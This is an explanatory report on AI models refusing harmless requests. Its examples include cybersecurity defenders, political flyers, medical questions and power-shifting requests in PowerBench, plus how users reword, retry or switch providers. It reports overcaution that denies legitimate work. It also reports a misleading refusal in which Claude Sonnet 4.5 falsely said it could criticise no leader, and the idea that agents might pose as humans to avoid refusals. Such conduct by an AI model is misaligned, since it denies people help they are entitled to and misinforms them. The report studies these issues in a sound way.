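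Medical questions come closer to what ordinary people need. *HealMed* (2026) collected answers to open-ended medical questions from four models in nine languages, with 400 answers per model in each language. It counted a response as a refusal only if it declined outright and gave no substantive information. GPT-4o, the oldest model, refused no questions in English, six in Swahili (1.5 percent), and eight in Zulu (2 percent). The newer GPT-5.4 refused two of 3,600 questions (0.06 percent), neither of them in Swahili or Zulu, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The language gap in OpenAI's models had therefore disappeared, at least under this strict definition.

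But answers in Swahili and Zulu were often poor. Across ten models, an AI judge scored 10 percent of the English answers, 47 percent of the Swahili answers and 60 percent of the Zulu answers below 3 out of 5. GPT-5.4 did about as well in the languages with less data as in the others, so the poor answers mostly affect people who use other models, including the open-weight ones. Bad answers seem to be the main harm to speakers of these languages, and refusals add little to it.

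If models learned a rule against delegated hiring mostly from English examples, they might apply it less reliably in Swahili. An English-speaking charity manager would then lose help that a Swahili-speaking one could still get by asking in Swahili.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

A gap between groups matters less when refusals are rare for everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, gives refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table compares these rates with those of two other recent Anthropic models.

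| Model | Through the API | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Software developers connect their own programs to a model through an API, while the public can use the same model on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. On the website, Anthropic also gives the model written instructions, including some about safety. These instructions make the model better at declining harmful requests but also seem to make it refuse slightly more harmless ones, so people who use the website get more false refusals than companies that connect their own software. This difference in *r* between ordinary and better-equipped users doesn't depend on the model guessing who they are.

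The difference costs little. At the website's rate for Fable 5.1, the charity manager would lose an average of about 1.4 cents on each $4 request, and her everyday requests should be refused less often than the sensitive ones in the test set. But the table doesn't separate users by education or fluency. All seven languages are widely spoken, and Anthropic supplied the prompts, which may be clearer than those of someone who struggles with English.

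Anthropic also measured these rates without its *classifiers*, separate programs that screen conversations in the finished product and can block them. The classifiers change little for most people, but they matter a great deal in a few occupations.

### People whose work resembles misuse

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, its classifiers passed flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no such switch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100 percent on biology and cybersecurity questions.

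Both figures can be right. If a thousand people each use the model once a day, and forty of them are biologists or security specialists who trigger the classifiers every time, then 96 percent of sessions run normally, but those forty people never get the model they chose. The value of *r* is zero for 960 users and 100 percent for the other forty, so the average of 4 percent describes none of them.

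Anthropic has since reduced these blocks. In its tests on real traffic, where an AI grader picked out purely defensive sessions, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it wanted a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks. If more capable models keep getting wider margins, the models most useful to specialists will also refuse their legitimate requests most often.

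Some of these blocks are deliberate. Fable 5.1 allows users to search source code for weaknesses, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. Attackers use the technique more often than defenders, though Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for using it. Because the block follows the company's rules, refusing a security specialist isn't a false refusal. She still loses the help, so a count of false refusals understates how much help people lose when they ask in good faith.

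Campbell and colleagues' study of student cyber-defence teams shows how uneven refusals can be within one occupation. The students wrote the study's 2,390 prompts under time pressure, during a contest against professional attackers, and all of their requests were legitimate. The models refused 12.2 percent of requests overall, but 43.8 percent of those about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer before someone uses them), 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious programs and 18.9 percent of those about responding to an attack. They refused no requests to read through activity logs.

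The models would have refused nearly half the requests of a student who had to secure the server during the contest, while a teammate with the same training and purpose who spent it reading logs would have found them perfectly helpful. The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other prompts.

The models refused more often when students stated a legitimate purpose. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were on the defending team or taking part in the contest, compared with 11.6 percent of requests without such a statement. Part of this difference could arise because people explain themselves more when a request looks suspicious. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authorisation from those prompts, refusals fell to 13.7 percent, so the statements themselves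 probably caused much of the increase. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, and the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

The highest refusal rate in the study, 50 percent, was for prompts that combined a statement of authorisation with attack vocabulary. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, five of which were refused, and about 130 prompts with any statement of authorisation. The main comparison is therefore reasonably solid, but the 50 percent figure could easily have been much lower or higher.

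The models seem to refuse prompts that are close in meaning to an attack, as much of a defender's work is. Single words don't explain most of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the attack words and the statements of authorisation scored 0.57, while one that used a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.83. This suggests that replacing one alarming word won't always get an answer.

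The study has two main limits. Its models all date from 2024, and their refusal rates varied widely, at 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also detected refusals by searching the responses for typical phrases, and they counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. A definition as strict as *HealMed*'s would have produced a figure lower than 12.2 percent.

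Some newer models may also no longer penalise claims of authorisation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 when it can't verify them, which the company considers a weakness. A model that accepts unverified claims is more useful to the student defenders, but also to an attacker who lies. Providers can avoid this trade-off only by checking the claims, which is the idea behind exemptions for verified professionals.

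### Whether less sophisticated users meet more refusals today

There is little evidence that current models refuse less sophisticated users more often. The clearest evidence comes from one 2024 model, Claude 3 Opus, and one combination of traits in invented biographies. The newer tests found small effects of education or didn't look at fluency, and none of these studies compares refusals among real users with different levels of education. A researcher could settle the question by asking consenting users about their schooling and English, then checking a sample of their conversations for false refusals. A modest gap remains possible, but one as large as that in Claude 3 Opus would be surprising in models that refuse so few harmless requests overall.

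The high refusal rates in cybersecurity and biology affect people with more technical skill than most. Some of them are still ordinary users, because a user counts as ordinary if refusals are hard for her to work around, whatever her education. A security specialist at a bank and a technician who looks after a clinic's computers may meet the same refusals, but the bank can pay for another system and the clinic may not be able to.

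Refusals meant to protect human control would probably cluster by occupation too. If a developer trained its models to leave hiring decisions to people, the false refusals would likely fall on requests that resemble delegated hiring, such as summarising applications, drafting interview questions or checking a job advertisement for bias. Recruiters and managers would then be in the same position as the student defenders. The charity manager could lose help that the rule was meant to allow, while people who never hire anyone would hardly notice the rule.

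## How models treat requests that would shift power

A rule against delegated hiring is still hypothetical, but people already ask models to help them win promotions, contracts and votes, and models refuse some of these requests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse by sending 24 of them requests for help in changing who holds power. Whether a user gets help depends on what the request would do to other people, but also heavily on which model she uses.

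### What PowerBench asks

Martorell and colleagues define power as a person's capacity to get the outcomes they want, for example by controlling money, decisions or what other people can do. Their 576 power-shifting requests fall into three equal groups. In the first, the user would gain power without taking it from anyone. In the second, someone else would lose power and the user would gain none. In the third, the user would take power from another party, gaining exactly as much as that party loses.

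In the benchmark, "power grabbing" means taking power from another party, and it includes requests much milder than the minister's plan to arrest judges. In one, a senior partner at an architecture firm wants to replace a colleague as managing partner and asks the model to draft the case to put to the other partners.

A language model wrote each request to a detailed specification, as a single message of about a hundred words. The user describes a situation, states a goal and asks for help, but never gives a motive or proposes a method, so a model can't object to the means. The requests vary in setting (such as work, government or private life), the kind of power at stake, the size of the party affected and how much power the user already has.

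Another 192 requests would not shift anyone's power but raise subjects that cautious models often avoid, such as dark fiction or risks to the user's own health. These controls help show whether a pattern is specific to power. In one, a researcher plans to take more than a prescribed dose of medicine to get through a busy week, and 22 of the 24 models refused to help.

Half of the models come from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Another AI model then judged every response, counting it as a refusal if it gave no significant help towards the user's goal. Refusals therefore included offers to help with a different goal, but not answers that came with warnings.

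### What makes a refusal more likely

On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce another party's power and 23.6 percent of requests to take it. All 24 models followed this order.

Models refuse requests to take power from others more often than we would expect from the other two refusal rates. If models objected only to a user's gain and to another party's loss, they should refuse at most 17.6 percent of these requests (3.1 plus 14.5). The actual rate is 6 percentage points higher, or between about 1 and 11 points higher allowing for error. Martorell and colleagues suggest that models may resist giving power to someone who is already willing to take it from others. They offer this only as a hypothesis because the three types of request used different stories.

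Models refused more often when the party losing power was larger. They refused 13.8 percent of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3 percent of requests to take it from a whole society. Most of the increase came between groups and societies. When Martorell and colleagues left out requests about health, the rates were 11.9 percent for an individual, 14.9 percent for a group and 38.7 percent for a society. The controls showed no such trend.

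In one request, the chair of a national records commission wanted to take over the final say on disputed public facts from a citizens' assembly. Eighteen of the 24 models refused to help. Only one refused to help an architect who wanted to become managing partner.

This pattern is welcome if refusals are meant to protect human control, because models are most reluctant when the public would lose its say. But refusals are harder to defend when the loss would fall on one person. Competing for a colleague's job is ordinary, and a rule like OpenAI's red line against eroding civic participation doesn't obviously cover it. Many of these refusals are probably false ones, but PowerBench can't show how many because Martorell and colleagues did not label each request as legitimate or illegitimate.

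Models refused 20.3 percent of the control requests, nearly the same share as for requests to take power. Models that refused more power-shifting requests also tended to refuse more of the controls. Much of what looks like concern about power may therefore be general caution, and people who use a cautious model also lose help with other sensitive subjects.

The user's existing power had only a weak effect on refusals. Martorell and colleagues compared newcomers, established users and dominant ones, and found no clear difference within any of the three types. When they pooled the types, the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by answers) rose by 36 percent with each step up in power. Preventing the concentration of power would be a reason to be much stricter with people who already dominate, but a newcomer and an incumbent can expect similar refusal rates, and the incumbent is more likely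 to have staff or a second provider to turn to.

### Nationality, language and AI agents

To test nationality, Martorell and colleagues assigned one country to the user and another to the affected party, then swapped them. Swapping the United States and China changed the raw refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. The difference was small because two larger effects partly cancel out. The odds of a refusal were 36 to 53 percent higher for users from China than for users from the United States, but models also refused more often when the affected party was Chinese than when it was American. When a Chinese user wants to take power from an American, the first effect makes a refusal more likely and the second makes it less likely.

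Overall, models were slightly more likely to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. American and Chinese models shared this tendency, so it doesn't appear to be a bias toward the developer's country.

Language made little difference on average, with at most 5 percentage points between the most and least refused of eight languages for any type of request. The differences within a single model could be much larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 11.8 percent of power-shifting requests in English and 27.6 percent in French. Ling 3.0 Flash, another Chinese model, refused only 6.1 percent in French but 26 percent in Swahili. Whether French speakers are at a disadvantage therefore depends on the model.

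Models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. They refused 29.7 percent of these users' requests to take power, compared with 21.8 percent of the same requests from users who did not say what they were. Refusals of the control requests rose less, from 20.3 to 23.3 percent. When the architect became an AI agent that already ran the firm's core systems, the number of models that refused rose from one to ten.

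This caution favours human control, but it is easy to get around, and Martorell and colleagues point out that it gives AI agents a reason to pose as people. The agents in these tests also sought power for themselves, whereas an agent that a company uses to rank job applicants acts for the company and seeks nothing for itself.

### The choice of model

The table shows the percentage of requests that six of the 24 models refused.

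| Model | Gaining power | Reducing another's power | Taking power | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.6 | 3.1 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 12.0 | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 11.5 | 28.6 | 14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.7 | 46.4 | 53.1 | 35.4 |
| Average of all 24 | 3.1 | 14.5 | 23.6 | 20.3 |

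Across the three types of power-shifting request, average refusal rates range from 1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 35.1 percent for Grok 4.3. The overall average varies much less with nationality, language or stated power.

Suppose the charity manager wants help to win a council contract from a rival charity. As before, the help is worth $4 to her and a workaround would cost $10. If each model refused her at its average rate for requests to take power, refusals would cost her about 10 cents per request with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $1.46 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The company manager, who can send a refused request to a second provider for $1, would still get the help and would lose about 37 cents per request with Claude Haiku 4.5. If the charity manager's office software comes with a particular chatbot, someone else has largely determined how much refusals will cost her.

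Most people would gain less by changing models than the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates suggests. The middle twelve models refused between 18 and 29 percent of requests to take power. For someone who uses a typical model, whether the target is a person or a society matters more than which model they use.

Grok 4.3's high rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. Martorell and colleagues retested eight models with reasoning on. At the higher of two reasoning settings, the odds of a refusal fell on average to about a fifth of their earlier level, which would lower a 20 percent refusal rate to about 5 percent. Grok 4.3's refusals of requests to take power fell by 41 points, to about 12 percent, while three other models changed by at most a point. Since many products use reasoning by default, the table probably overstates how often some users are refused, and the gap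 between models may be narrower in practice.

People also don't use all models equally. Martorell and colleagues collected a month of traffic figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, and found that GPT-5.6 Luna received 40 percent of the requests sent to these 24 models. Weighting each model's refusal rate by its share of this traffic gives an average of about 10 percent for power-shifting requests, compared with about 14 percent when every model counts equally. However, most people use AI through applications such as ChatGPT, so this traffic may not represent them.

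Even the lower figure is high compared with refusal rates for harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13.9 percent of power-shifting requests in PowerBench, but under 1 percent of the harmless requests in Anthropic's own API tests. The tests use different prompts and judges, so the ratio means little. Still, a low overall rate of false refusals doesn't guarantee a low rate for requests about power.

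The exact rates also depend on the AI judge used to identify refusals. The original judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88 percent of 60 sample responses. When a second AI judge graded the answers of five models, it found a refusal rate of 12 percent, compared with the original judge's 16 percent. Comparisons between conditions depended less on the judge. In 71 of 75 comparisons, the two judges agreed on whether a change of nationality, or from human to AI agent, made refusals more or less common.

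The requests were also single messages from invented users. A real user might explain herself after a refusal, and the model might then help. PowerBench measures only the first answer, which is accurate for users who give up at once but may overstate how often those who persist are denied help.

### Refusals to criticise governments

When a model refuses a request that would shift power, the refusal protects human control only if people already have enough of that power. Citizens who organise a protest are trying to reduce their rulers' power or change how the rulers use it, so a model that refuses to help them protects the rulers.

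The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested requests of this kind. In March 2026 the board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten models from six companies to write two kinds of critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. It also asked for yes-or-no opinions about leaders and for content that justified or joked about violence against them.

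The board chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, the prompts named a leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. The board sent every prompt five times, in English, from Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. It labelled refusals with AI classifiers, which agreed with human reviewers 97 percent of the time.

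| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content about violence | 94% | 92% |

Models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write critical material about the restrictive governments as about the other group. General caution about foreign politics can't easily explain the gap, because models treated the two groups alike when asked for opinions or violent content. They also tended to refuse flyers more often than limericks, which suggests that they were more likely to refuse material people could use to organise.

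Refusal rates varied greatly by model, as they did in PowerBench. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of those about the permissive jurisdictions but 30 percent of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, listed in the study as Claude Sonnet 4, refused 16 and 59 percent, respectively.

Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, yet its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive jurisdictions, so laws against criticism can't fully explain the refusals. The Oversight Board says it can't tell whether the differences come from training data, later safety training or deliberate restrictions.

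Some refusals were misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one answer it said it couldn't criticise him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who believed the explanation would conclude that rewording her request was pointless. A false explanation can therefore make a refusal more harmful, because the user might give up even though another attempt or another model would have given her the flyer.

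These refusals deny help to people trying to hold a government to account. A government can answer its critics through its own press office, while a small group of protesters may depend on whatever tool is free. Refusing both sides equally would therefore still hurt the protesters more. The Oversight Board did not test requests from governments, so its figures don't show whether models refuse both sides equally.

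There is a case for some of these refusals, because in a country that jails its critics, a flyer can endanger the person who hands it out. Several models mentioned this risk, but a warning would address it while leaving the decision to the user. The Oversight Board is concerned about people in free countries, such as protesters in Brisbane objecting to events in China. But its flyer prompt said the protest was in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was there too. A prompt that placed the protest in Brisbane would test the board's concern more directly.

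The harm from each refusal may also be small, because most people can write a flyer without AI. It would grow if campaigners and their opponents came to rely on AI for research, translation and organising. A developer that wants to protect human control would therefore need a rule that considers who holds power now. A rule against helping to reduce another party's power would cover both a plan to weaken a citizens' assembly and a petition against a president.

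### Requests to make a decision for the user

A manager who asks an AI system to choose a new employee isn't asking for power, even though her colleagues lose their vote on the hire. Martorell and colleagues exclude losses that would require a step beyond the user's request, so they leave out the gradual process that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, come closer to testing delegation. They measured six ways in which a model can support a person's ability to shape their own future:

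- asking for missing information
- respecting unusual values
- correcting false claims
- leaving important decisions to the user
- helping a student without giving away the answer
- declining to act as a friend, partner or professional

The test of important decisions contains 500 requests. In one, a woman with early breast cancer asks the model to choose between two operations and promises to tell her surgeons whatever it decides. In another, a father asks whether to move his family from Chicago to São Paulo for a job. An AI judge deducted points from responses that failed to leave the decision to the user.

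The 25 models scored 39.2 percent on average. Anthropic's models scored 59.5 percent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. These scores are points on a scale, not refusal rates. Models typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

The scores probably understate how readily models leave decisions to people. In early trials the models did so consistently, and Sturgeon and colleagues then added arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's exhaustion. Without those arguments, the models might have hesitated more to make the decision for the user.

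A model that scores high on one kind of support may not score high on another. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values, with 25.1 percent. In that test, a user might insist on hexagonal furniture at any price, and a model lost points for steering the user towards a more practical choice. A model can decline to take over a decision and still push the user towards a particular answer.

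Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 with different system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users interact with it. One prompt contained instructions to support the user's autonomy and not take control of important decisions, and another contained instructions to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary caveats. On important decisions, scores were 30 points higher on average with the first prompt. The gap was 51 points for DeepSeek V3.2 but only 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because the first prompt included instructions for the behaviour that raises scores on the test.

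These results matter for who a rule about delegation would burden. A company that builds its own hiring software writes the system prompt, and one sentence there might remove most of the hesitation in many models. The charity manager uses a finished chatbot whose instructions someone else wrote. Only a model that behaves the same under either prompt, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly did, would treat the two managers alike.

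Even so, evidence about personal decisions may not apply to institutions. Sturgeon and colleagues want models to leave important decisions to users because people should be the source of their own actions. The hiring manager is deciding about other people's lives, and she can still ignore the model's choice. Her colleagues lose influence, and they take no part in the conversation. A refusal based on the combined effect of many requests would have to protect them and people like them, whereas this test is concerned with the user's control over her own actions.

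PowerBench, the Oversight Board's study and HumanAgencyBench therefore do not measure how often models refuse everyday institutional delegation. A direct test could ask models to summarise the manager's two hundred applications, rank them and pick one person. Researchers would vary how many posts the employer fills each year and whether a person makes the final choice. They would send each request through a public website and an API, with and without a written rule against delegated hiring. Comparing the answers would show how many harmless summaries the rule blocks for each delegated choice it prevents, and whether small employers lose more summaries than large ones.

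## Who rewords, switches provider or gives up

In the example, a refusal stops the charity manager but only delays the company manager because her workaround cost, *k*, is $10 and his is $1. No published study seems to have measured real values of *k* by following refused users from one provider to the next. The indirect evidence comes from chat logs, professionals who changed models and people who lost access to an online service. It suggests that organisations and skilled users usually find a workaround, sometimes slowly, while many casual users give up after one refusal.

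### What happens in the next message

The best evidence on what users do right after a refusal comes from Kireyev, who compared near-identical prompts that the same model refused in some cases and answered in others. His data come from two free research websites between 2023 and 2025, which is old for AI. The table shows how a refusal changed the share of users who sent another message, for six models on one of the sites. It covers only conversations whose first prompt was scored as at least slightly risky by an automatic filter.

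| Model | Period | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | Apr–Jun 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Jun 2023–Feb 2024 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, first version | Nov 2023–Mar 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, second version | Jan–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | Aug–Nov 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Apr–Jul 2025 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |

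Users in the later rows were less likely to continue a conversation whether or not the model refused, which partly explains why refusals seem to put people off less in those rows. Kireyev's figures imply that about 31 percent of the users refused by the second GPT-4 Turbo would have sent another message without the refusal, compared with about 10 percent of those refused by GPT-4o. Refusals prevented roughly three in ten of those messages in both cases.

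Across the 13 groups of conversations with enough data, about one in seven continued after a refusal (3,046 of 22,242), though many of the others would have ended after a helpful answer too. Of the follow-up messages that contained any text, 58 percent repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20 percent tried to pressure or trick the model into answering.

People who left could start a new conversation and ask again, so leaving did not always mean giving up. One user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same yes-or-no question twice in a month, leaving when the model refused and continuing when it answered. Another prompt, for an invented episode based on the Disney film *Encanto*, appears ten times in the logs, and the model refused it nine times. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each takes 15 seconds, a persistent user would get an answer in two and a half minutes on average, without any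 particular skill. The one-in-ten rate is based on a single success, so the true rate could be quite different.

Kireyev did not separate experienced users from beginners. The closest thing to such a split is the GPT-3.5 Turbo row, where refusals may even have increased the number of follow-up messages. Many of that model's users were persistent, and *k* was close to zero for them, because 41 percent of their follow-ups after a refusal were empty messages, which made the model try again and often produced the refused content. When Kireyev compared only different people with each other, the estimated increase shrank from 8.2 points to 1.9, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

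The wording of a refusal may also affect whether users follow up. Short refusals from the first GPT-4 Turbo reduced follow-ups by 16.6 points, and long ones by 9.6. Longer refusals may more often include an explanation or an alternative, but Kireyev did not test whether this accounts for the difference.

A log can't show whether a user got what they needed. In the pilot study for *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants described their own conversations, including what they did after a bad answer. One person who had been coding said it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting so I stopped", and another went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT did well. A third sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation four out of five, although about a tenth of what the model had told them was wrong. These examples involve bad answers rather than refusals, but researchers would also have to ask users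 whether a long conversation after a refusal got them what they needed.

Persistent users can also get past refusals on current systems. Testers from the US government's audit office did so on four of the most widely used AI platforms in 2026, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

### Security specialists who changed models

In July 2026, an automated attack hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused to process the logs, which contained real attack commands. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, reports that the staff then did the analysis with an open-weight model on machines they controlled.

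*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company deeplearning.ai, names the substitute as GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It also reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused requests from the writer's own team, including one for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker.

Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks refusals push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models, which they can install on their own networks without anyone's approval. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on refusals in security work, includes his view and quotes Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, whose colleagues use models on their own machines to look for software flaws.

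Stagno's reason is partly secrecy. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and the company wants to keep it in-house. Some specialists who use local models would therefore do so even if commercial models never refused them, and refusals add almost no burden for them.

These reports establish that some people switch. They are much weaker evidence of how many do, because a team that solved its problem may report it, while a technician who gave up usually doesn't. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them, while most defenders can't. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject, and it gives no count of either group. But its claim fits the Hugging Face case, where the company had suitable machines and people who run models for a living. The technician at the clinic has neither, and stands to save $4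 worth of effort.

None of the reports gives the time or money spent on switching. During an attack, even a short delay could be the largest part of *k*.

### A powerful customer and its supplier

The best-documented change of provider involves the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and arose from a contract term rather than a model's refusal of a single request. The department's contract barred certain uses of Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the ban and could not directly see what the department did with the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

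In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that his department had many other vendors and gave Anthropic until the evening of the 27th to agree. Anthropic did not agree. On the 27th, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence contracts.

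The switch was not quick, even though the military had other vendors. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems, although ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified systems with their usual safeguards lifted.

In early March, OpenAI announced an agreement that effectively replaced Claude with ChatGPT, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). It added Oracle a few hours later, so Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) counts eight. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT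 joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Even then, some classified work still ran on Claude. In September, officials expected to move the last of it by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to the BBC, as cited in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the department had stopped using Claude by 5 October, more than a month later than planned because the model was built into several of its systems. The whole change took a little over seven months.

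The legal dispute continues. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The two courts were considering designations made under different laws.

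Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

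Seven months of work across a military bureaucracy is a very high *k* in dollars. The department evidently valued having no limits even more, so it counts as a determined user in the sense used here. Someone looking only at the absolute size of *k* would have concluded the opposite.

The cost formula leaves out a powerful customer's ability to make the supplier pay for a limit. In the Washington case, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A charity manager who is annoyed with her chatbot can only cancel a subscription. Other suppliers can see Anthropic's figure, and some may decide that limits on government customers are too expensive to keep. The next government customer would then find it easier to switch.

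Government agencies can also get refusals removed by complaining, without switching providers. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic heard about the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its work.

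Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* argues that protections built into an AI system would guard human rights better than terms negotiated between a company and a government, because outsiders can hardly check what a military does with a model. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance would be harder to misuse secretly than one restricted only by a contract. But the department replaced its supplier over a contract clause, and it could also replace a model that refuses. The seven months of delay might be the main protection in either case. We also can't tell from the change of supplier whether the department has used any model for either of the two purposes.

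### When a whole service disappears

Bans on a service make workarounds easier to study, because everyone in a place loses access on the same day, whatever they were asking for. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared Italians with programmers in other European countries before and after the ban.

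Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for tools that hide a user's location and made more use of Tor, one such tool. Half of two days' output is one day's, so each programmer lost roughly a day's work. For a programmer who would have used ChatGPT a hundred times during the ban, that is about five minutes per use, assuming an eight-hour day.

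Kreitmeir and Raschky later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found that the ban's effect depended on experience. Experienced programmers got less done on routine tasks during the ban, while less experienced ones briefly wrote more and better code without ChatGPT. If this is right, the less experienced programmers lost little or nothing, and the value of the help, *v*, was lower for them than they probably believed. The one-day estimate is therefore rough, and both studies describe how people worked with the tools of 2023.

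Scientists got round a longer-lasting block in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, including China and Russia. In *Where There's a Will There's a Way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy trained a program to recognise abstracts polished by ChatGPT from words that early versions favoured, such as "delve". By August 2023, about 12.6 percent of the research papers they examined on three preprint sites showed signs of ChatGPT use, and the rate was 7.7 percent higher in countries without legal access than in the others. This pattern appeared before any major legal alternative was widely available in China.

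Without the block, scientists in China and Russia might have used ChatGPT even more, since they mostly write their papers in a second language and help with English is worth more to them. Still, the finding shows that a geographic ban failed to stop many educated people with a good reason to get past it. The evidence covers only scientists in 2023, and scientists often have colleagues abroad and know how to reach a blocked website.

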